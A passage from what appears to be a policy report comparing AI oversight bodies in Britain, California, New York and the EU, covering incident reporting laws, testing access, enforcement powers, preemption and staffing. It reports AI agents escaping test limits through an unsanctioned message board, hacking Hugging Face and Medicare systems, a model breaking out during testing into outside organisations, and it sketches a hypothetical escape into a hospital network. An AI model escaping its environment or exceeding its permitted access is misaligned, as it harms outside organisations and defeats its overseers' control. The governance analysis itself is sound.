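Parliament was already asking whether voluntary arrangements were enough. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. She asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). That month, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

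In another incident, AI agents from OpenAI breached Australia's Medicare systems, and the Australian prime minister complained that the company had taken far too long to reveal it. Narayan warned that a major attack of this kind on Britain was "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

On 12 October the government announced that the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Officials would have to work out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that such an incident could spread faster and further than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The institute's staff know how agents behave when they evade controls,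 so the planning drew directly on expertise they had built up through voluntary testing.

Ministers also promised to look at stronger legal protections. They had a suitable bill already in the House of Lords.

### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks. The bill also covers data centers and lets regulators designate important suppliers to these services as "critical suppliers", which then have security duties. In the May exchange, an MP asked whether the government would change the bill because of AI. The minister replied that the bill already included data centers and that the government would keep the question under review.

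Five months later the government changed it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October, a week after ministers told Parliament they were considering one. It describes the aim as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats.

Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly and critically in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for UnHerd. Smith argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them, test their systems and require them to run tests. Companies that did not comply could face sanctions. The two descriptions are compatible, because a government can take wide powers for a fairly narrow purpose.

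The bill would apply to a developer through its customers. If an electricity company uses an American AI model to help manage its network, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, because the company provides an essential service. Smith adds that this could happen even if the company, or a data center, used a product built on an open-weight model. The developer might then have duties in Britain without having sold anything to the company or data center.

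As introduced, the bill's general rules allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. If the same limit applied to an AI developer with turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £800 million. A fine of that size would matter to a large company with British customers, but it would be much harder to collect from a foreign laboratory that released its model for free and had no business in the country.

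The bill normally leaves inspection and fines to each sector's regulator, such as Ofgem for energy, while ministers can give directions on national security. Smith describes the AI powers as belonging to the government and expects politicians to apply the sanctions. The government planned to consult the industry and make secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers issue under an Act, which could still change how ministers and regulators share the work. Narayan's October statement did not give the institute an enforcement role.

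Smith also objected that ministers had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments. Smith expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. The House of Commons did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, though debates at that stage are usually short. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November. Even if it passed, the government would still have to write the detailed rules.

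The clause is the closest Britain has come to stronger oversight, but it may not cover what the institute lost in September. A company becomes a critical supplier because an essential service depends on it, which normally happens after a model's release. A developer whose model is already used in British hospitals might have to accept an inspection, but it is less clear that the government could make it hand over its next model before launch. Models that only consumers use could fall outside the bill.

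John Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits these events quite well. Agents had hacked a well-known company and a foreign health system, and the government used a bill that was already close to passing. The evidence that the institute shaped the clause is thinner. Ministers named it as a partner in planning for incidents, and its research on loss of control probably made them take that risk more seriously. But no public drafting history connects its staff with the text, and a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords would have received an AI amendment even without the institute.

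### The Commons committee's report

On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked how the companies worked with the institute. The institute's representatives appeared last, with senior officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee promised to assess the cyber bill's new protections against this evidence. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, five weeks after the hearing.

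The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public body and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The third has received the least attention. A developer could give the institute everything it asked for, read a report that the model was dangerous, and still release the model.

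Statutory access would deal with only the first of these. The committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting and the lack of a power to restrict or stop deployment as separate gaps. It also pointed to the lack of controls on models that companies use internally before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in this kind of internal use. An institute that saw models only shortly before launch would miss dangers that arise during this earlier period.

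The committee wanted the government to make the final decisions about acceptable risk, answer to Parliament for them, and draw on evidence from research institutions. It also said the institute's voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff "must be protected and strengthened". These points support having a body with legal powers work alongside the institute, rather than having the institute impose penalties.

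MPs acknowledged that British law alone would not be enough, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. The committee therefore also called for evidence on an international convention, which Britain could promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply was not due before January.

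### Should the testers also enforce?

The main argument for keeping the institute separate from any regulator is that developers would speak to it more candidly. Its researchers need developers to explain how a model works, where its safeguards are weak and what worries their own staff. An engineer who expects the questioner to impose a fine will probably consult a lawyer before answering. Being part of a regulator might also change how the institute tests models. If it had to defend every finding in court, it would have reason to prefer well-established tests, although new dangers often need new ones.

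The case for giving the institute legal powers is that companies can stop cooperating whenever they want. A company that wants to hide a weak model or rush a launch has the strongest reason to refuse a test, and that is also when the public would gain most from one. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) used the factory inspectorate of 1833 to show why governments need expert institutions. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The government then appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills.

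The example supports stronger powers than the minister gave the institute. The four inspectors could enter mills, issue rules and punish offenders. If they had needed the mill owners' permission to visit, they would probably have seen the best-run mills. The order also differs, since the factory laws came before the inspectors. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness told a committee in 2026 that ministers had first built up capability, partly through the institute, and then aimed to regulate quickly where things went wrong.

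Separating access from enforcement would resolve much of the disagreement. Britain already does this in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a legal right to evidence after a crash, but its purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority handles licenses and penalties. Parliament could give the AI institute a right to examine models and leave fines and bans to a regulator. Companies would still worry about what the institute passed on, so Parliament would have to specify which findings it must share and which it could keep confidential.

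This arrangement has drawbacks. The regulator would need people who could understand the institute's results, and both bodies would recruit from the same small group. The institute might find a serious fault and then wait while another agency repeated the work. Britain's experience with medicines also gives some reason to think that combining the roles need not end cooperation. Kenneth Robinson planned to merge the Dunlop Committee's staff with the new licensing staff, and companies kept bringing their drugs to Britain. But drug companies needed a license to sell there, while an AI developer might decide that the British market did not justify the effort.

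Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The delays in Britain occurred without any frontier AI law. The higher EU figure is a reason to take seriously the risk that regulation delays releases, though the figures do not show how much of the difference AI regulation caused.

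The two failures of access in the institute's record call for different remedies. A statutory right to examine models would have been most useful in 2024, when companies were apparently withholding models even though no conflicting legal duty prevented them from sharing. In September 2026 it would have strengthened Britain's position in negotiations, but the companies would still have had to weigh a British fine against the risk of angering their own government, which had imposed export controls on one of them that summer. An agreement with the US government on who tests first, and for how long, might protect the institute's access better than a penalty in such cases.

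## State offices in California and New York

Unlike the UK institute, public offices in California and New York receive information that AI developers are required by law to send. But neither state's office tests models or can stop a release. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties.

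The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of the office. Large developers must also send summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Members of the public can report incidents too.

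Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

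The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office must write an annual summary for the Legislature and the governor, with combined figures that identify no company. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official register of agency reports.

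The office cannot fine anyone. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers must report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

Each year a different agency, the Department of Technology, must recommend whether to change three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This assignment does not include the definition of an incident.

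SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. A group of 14 unpaid members would plan it, report by January 2027 and then dissolve. The planning can start only if the Legislature funds it, so SB 53 by itself gave the state no computers or engineers.

### The board that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons. The board would have had to approve state regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should check developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics attacked other parts of the bill, including new liability for harm and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

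After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 followed a year later and did not create a board. The Department of Technology can recommend a lower computing threshold, but the Legislature has to pass it, whereas SB 1047 would have let officials make that change by regulation. SB 53 is therefore more exposed to what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, in which a rule stays the same while changing conditions alter its effect.

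### New York's office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments copy most of California's definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the act required an annual independent audit. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not require an audit but does require large developers to explain how they use outside assessors.

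New York's office is stronger than California's in several respects.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred |
| Summaries of internal risks | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the office accepts |
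| Registration | None | Large developers, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting | To carry out the Act, including new reporting duties |
| Fees | None | Large developers share the cost of administering the Act |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Advice on changing the law | Department of Technology, on three definitions | The office, on the whole Act |
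| First annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 |

Registration in New York is a little like licensing, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts and paid its share of the costs. But the Act does not allow the office to reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous. The office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company that has to register. The attorney general could probably seek a larger penalty.

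The New York office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run. The office can require developers to send it more information, such as follow-up reports after an incident, if it decides that this would help safety and transparency. It can therefore expand some of its own access without new legislation, which neither the UK institute nor California's office can do.

### The first year

New York's reporting duties, penalties and rulemaking power all begin on 1 January 2027, so most of the work so far has been preparation. In September 2026 Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the office, now called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The new deputy director is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).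 His background suits an office that will mostly check filings, but DIGIT will also need people who can tell whether a company's account of a model's behavior is plausible.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was still hiring.

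California's law has been in force longer, but outsiders know little about its use. Incident reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January, so the public cannot tell how many reports, if any, the Office of Emergency Services has received. Enforcement would be easier to see because the attorney general has to go to court. Much of the press coverage in the law's first year concerned an incident that the law did not cover.

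### One incident in two states

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer is using an unreleased model for its own programming. The model breaks out of its restricted environment and gets into a hospital's network in New York. On 3 March the company learns that equipment failed and a patient was injured. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so both states' laws apply:

- by 4 March, if other patients are still in danger, the company must warn a suitable authority
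- by 6 March, it must report to DIGIT
- by 18 March, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services

Each report gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The two offices would learn that something serious had happened and which company was responsible, but they would not automatically get the model, its activity logs, or an explanation of how it escaped. New York could require some of this if DIGIT had already adopted a rule on follow-up information.

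Neither office could order the company to switch the model off, submit it for testing or postpone its release. The offices could alert agencies with other powers, and an attorney general could sue if the company had reported late, made misleading statements or broken its own published safety framework. If the company had done everything it promised, it would have broken neither law, even though its model had injured someone. The hospital and the patient could still sue under ordinary law.

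The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to this weakness before SB 53 took effect. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the group objected that the law has no emergency response mechanism and does not require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use to reduce that risk.

California's SB 53 did not require a report when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the breach did not meet the law's threshold. This is plausible given the law's definitions. Hacking a software company is unlikely to injure anyone, and the damage would have to exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic. The category for deceptive models excludes tests designed to provoke the deception and requires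 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York uses the same four categories, so a similar breach there might also go unreported. DIGIT could try to require reports of near misses by rule, though a company might argue in court that such a rule went beyond the Act. California's office would need new legislation to do the same. Both offices might still learn of such a breach from a large developer's quarterly summary, if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

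### California's proposals for stronger law

The breach gave California politicians a reason to revisit SB 53. In August OpenAI asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

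The resulting recommendations go much further than SB 53. The state would set minimum standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would have to report more incidents. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Two newly signed laws, on independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, would provide part of this system.

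The recommendations would count as hardening if they became law, but they are only modest evidence that the Office of Emergency Services helped bring them about. The Government Operations Agency consulted the office when it wrote them. It also consulted four outside experts, including Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute, so the institute's experience may have reached California through him. But SB 1047 had already dealt with audits and shutdowns in 2024, before California had any office for AI incidents. This fits John Kingdon's theory well, since a policy idea survived without an institution until a crisis made it attractive again.

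The proposals still need the Legislature, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor may want different rules, or none.

### An existing agency or a new one

California saved money and time by sending AI reports to its existing Office of Emergency Services. The office can already reach police, hospitals and the governor at any hour, which would matter if a model were attacking a power grid. Nobody is likely to abolish it over a dispute about AI. But its leaders have to put wildfires and earthquakes first, and SB 53 does not require the office to employ anyone who understands frontier models. If it assigned AI reports to one overworked official, outsiders might not notice for years.

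A separate board would have been harder to neglect because AI would have been its only job. But it would also have been easier to attack, and it could have started slowly if politicians had left some of its nine seats empty. David Lewis's survival figures are another reason to be cautious about boards that lack fixed terms and party balance.

New York's DIGIT has its own name, staff and income, but it can rely on a department that has long supervised banks and insurers, handled their confidential records and charged them for the cost. That department already requires financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that a platform financial regulators already use could also carry confidential AI reports between states. The department's experience is useful for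 collecting and protecting information, but less so for judging whether a model's safeguards work, which the British and American testing bodies have spent three years learning to do.

### The threat of preemption

The federal government could end much of these offices' work. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, as Spangler reports, called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and created a task force to challenge state laws inconsistent with it. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state has violated federal law or the Constitution. New York opened DIGIT's portal eleven months after the order.

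The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a congressional discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace the frontier laws of all three states. The draft would also write the US center into statute, as would the separate bill that the House science committee approved, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

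Supporters of the Great American AI Act want one national standard. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Representative Erin Houchin warns of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". That is a fair concern about AI laws in general but a weak one about California's and New York's, because their main definitions match and a company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will also have met California's 15-day deadline.

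If Congress preempted the duties that state laws place on AI developers, California's Office of Emergency Services would survive but would stop receiving compulsory reports, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Department of Technology could still study AI, and planning for CalCompute could probably continue because it places no duty on private companies. New York's DIGIT would be at greater risk. Its fees protect it from state budget cuts, but the fees and its reporting powers depend on the same Act, so preemption could remove both its income and its work. New York could keep the staff by paying them from general taxes, perhaps to advise the Department of Financial Services on how banks use AI.

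The three-year limit would help less than it seems to, because even if the state laws applied again afterwards, the people who knew how to administer them would probably have left. The analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment left when Congress stopped funding it.

Federal law could also replace the states' reports without displacing their laws. Both states allow their offices to accept federal reporting rules at least as strict as their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's SB 53 would not. If California accepted a federal system, its office might have to ask the federal government about incidents at companies in the state.

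What the country would lose from preemption depends on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal duty to report incidents to the US center could give its engineers information they now get only when developers agree to share it, and they are better placed than either state's officials to interpret it. If Congress preempted the state laws and made the center permanent without creating this duty, developers would have fewer legal obligations to report incidents to any public office.

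## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union planned its AI law together with the office that would enforce it. Negotiators agreed on the outline of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office a month later. Legislators set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission would no longer have to rely on voluntary cooperation alone. Since then it has been able to demand access to an AI model, restrict its sale and fine its developer, none of which the UK institute or the US center can do.

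### A part of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Act's definition, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission. This gives a small team the backing of an institution with long experience of investigating technology companies. Although the Office has a basis in statute, it has little formal independence from the commissioners who lead it, and they have other interests to weigh, such as trade. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

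The Act applies to companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control, must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

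A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities. It can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation of the model concerned. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after the powers began, reported that the panel had only recently met for the first time. The Office had also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

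### The code of practice

The Act tells developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts, with the Office's support, drafted a voluntary code of practice in 2025 that provides much of the missing detail. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes down how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and sends the Office a report on each of its most advanced models. The Office's staff can then compare what the company promised with what it did, which is much easier than working out for themselves whether it has reduced a risk enough.

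*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not. The Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign, and that others can expect more requests for information. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU. The code can still guide supervision, but the Commission has lost one way to give it more legal force.

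For a year the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, using the code and the Act's duties. These resembled the Dunlop Committee's voluntary drug reviews, except that everyone involved knew when oversight would stop depending only on consent.

### How each power works

The Commission's first power is to request information. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* shows that the Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Office may talk to the company first but does not have to.

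The Office can evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The request for access must state the reasons for it, a deadline and the possible fines.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the practical rules. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, source code and the computers it runs on, and can demand access as deep as the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch what the testers do. It can also appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the past 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but could rule out some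 of the people who know frontier models best.

The third power, under Article 93 of the AI Act, lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk, the Commission can also request measures to reduce it. The company may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

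If the Commission sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the July regulation lets it keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This is much closer to a power to stop a release than any power Britain has, and it has a clearer legal basis than the export controls that the US Commerce Secretary used against Anthropic. But a company might argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself such a power in a procedural regulation. Developers also do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Office would have to learn of the danger in time to act.

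The European Commission's *Article 101* backs the AI Office's other powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks the Act's main rules, refuses to provide information or blocks an evaluation, so it cannot count on a smaller fine by hiding evidence.

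Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the evidence, although in some cases only its outside lawyers and experts can read the confidential parts. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to act, but each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of about ten years.

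### The Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's new powers began. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which had been due to start applying in August 2026, but did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

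The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their own authorities. This is some of the best evidence from any of these countries about what happens when legislators pass duties before the supporting institutions are ready. The duties remained in the law, but companies got at least 16 more months before the first of them applied.

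The Omnibus postponed those duties but gave the Office more work. The Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the Act on most AI products that a company builds on its own model, or on one from the same corporate group. It also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office would normally handle a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, while a national authority would normally still handle a small firm's product built on someone else's model.

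The Office has stronger investigative powers over these products than over the models themselves. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a national court's permission where national law requires it. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. The power to enter offices would help less with a developer whose researchers and computers are all in California.

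The Omnibus requires the Office to have "adequate resources", including permanent technical staff, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. Christoph had warned in May that the Office was already too small for its job and that the extra responsibilities would make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office.

### The first cases

Before its powers began, the Commission had to rely on consent, much as Britain did. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, The Next Web reported, and the company agreed only in June 2026. The UK institute, which had no prospect of legal powers at the time, had worked on Mythos before its release. Expertise and good relations with the company apparently got the institute access sooner than an impending law did for the Commission, though the approaching deadline may still have helped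 the Commission.

The first reported use of the new powers came in September, when the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not asked every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

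The Commission also had two incidents to investigate. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In the other, which Anthropic disclosed, one of the company's models reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organizations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked leading developers whether their models ran in environments they could not escape, how outsiders evaluated the models and how the companies monitored their use.

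On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Even if it opens proceedings, it may close them without a fine or accept commitments from the companies.

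### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defense may be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them. Without the exemption, a developer would have to meet every rule before running an experiment, and might do less safety testing or do it outside Europe.

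People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would add little to that article.

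The Act's exemption for testing before release would apply less clearly if an agent ran on a model that the company already sold in the EU. The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, though a company could reply that it never meant its agent to leave the laboratory. The Commission has asked whether the hacks affected any organizations in the EU. If they did, the case that they created a risk there would be stronger.

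If the companies are right, the EU has a gap much like the one in California's law, which also did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The Office could act on the sale of a dangerous model but not on an accident during its creation. Legislators could close the gap, and the Act already gives them an occasion to consider it. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to report on possible amendments by August 2028 and to examine whether the Office needs more powers or resources.

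### Germany and South Korea

Germany's new AI security institute cannot take on the AI Office's role, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The institute could still test models and share its findings with the Office, and this may be the help the Office most needs.

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in a public research center in November 2024 and then gave it a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The House bill would likewise give the US center a legal basis. The science ministry, not the institute, enforces the Korean Act, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

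### Powers before testers

The Commission seems to have gained its authority before most of the technical expertise it needs, whereas the UK institute developed its expertise first. The Commission's scientific panel had barely met when enforcement began, and the rules on how to evaluate a model took effect eight days later. By early December the press had reported requests for information but no compulsory evaluation. Lawyers can write such requests and judge whether a reply is complete, but it takes engineers to find out whether a model would escape from a test environment.

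The gap is easy to overstate. By August 2026 the Office had existed for two and a half years, and its staff had learned a good deal from the code and the compliance dialogues. It can also hire outside experts, although Christoph says qualified ones are scarce. A legal deadline may even have sped up the hiring.

The Commission's quick start is hard to credit to the statute alone, because the EU differs from Britain and the United States in many other ways. Most frontier developers are foreign, so enforcement falls mainly on companies with few European workers and voters. The Commission also tends to act early. It opened a case against X within months of its powers over large online platforms taking effect in August 2023, though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI cases are moving at a similar pace, which suggests that the institution matters as well as the Act.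 To separate the two effects, researchers would need to study similar powers in a country without the EU's history of regulating technology companies, and neither Britain nor the United States has introduced such powers.

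## Money, staff and pay

The EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but has struggled to hire enough engineers to use them. The other bodies also compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much. The table gives the date of each figure, and a dash marks missing data.

| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Up to $10m a year (fiscal 2026) | £66m a year, about $88m (June 2026) | €46.5m, possibly over several years (autumn 2025) | – | – |
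| All staff | – | About 200 (June 2026) | More than 140 (early 2026) | – | First full-time hire (September 2026) |
| Technical staff | – | More than 100 (June 2026) | Most of the 40 or more in the safety unit (early 2026) | – | – |
| Top technical pay | About $195,000 on the ordinary scale (2025) | £145,000, about $195,000 (August 2026) | About $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) | – | – |
| Hiring route | US citizens only, no team hiring (September 2026) | Outside the usual pay rules, open to most nationalities (August 2026) | EU citizens, contracts of up to six years (July 2026) | – | – |
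| Yearly turnover | – | – | – | – | – |

The figure for the British budget comes from the AI Security Institute itself and is roughly consistent with the Associated Press's estimate, carried by ABC News, that the US center gets about one-eighth as much. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the UK institute an additional £120 million, nearly twice its yearly budget (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

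The AI Security Institute's headcount is less certain. Its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, gives about 200 staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at around 250 in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about 100 employees, which looks like the technical staff alone. The institute may have shrunk while hiring more specialists, or the totals of 250 and 200 may treat contractors differently.

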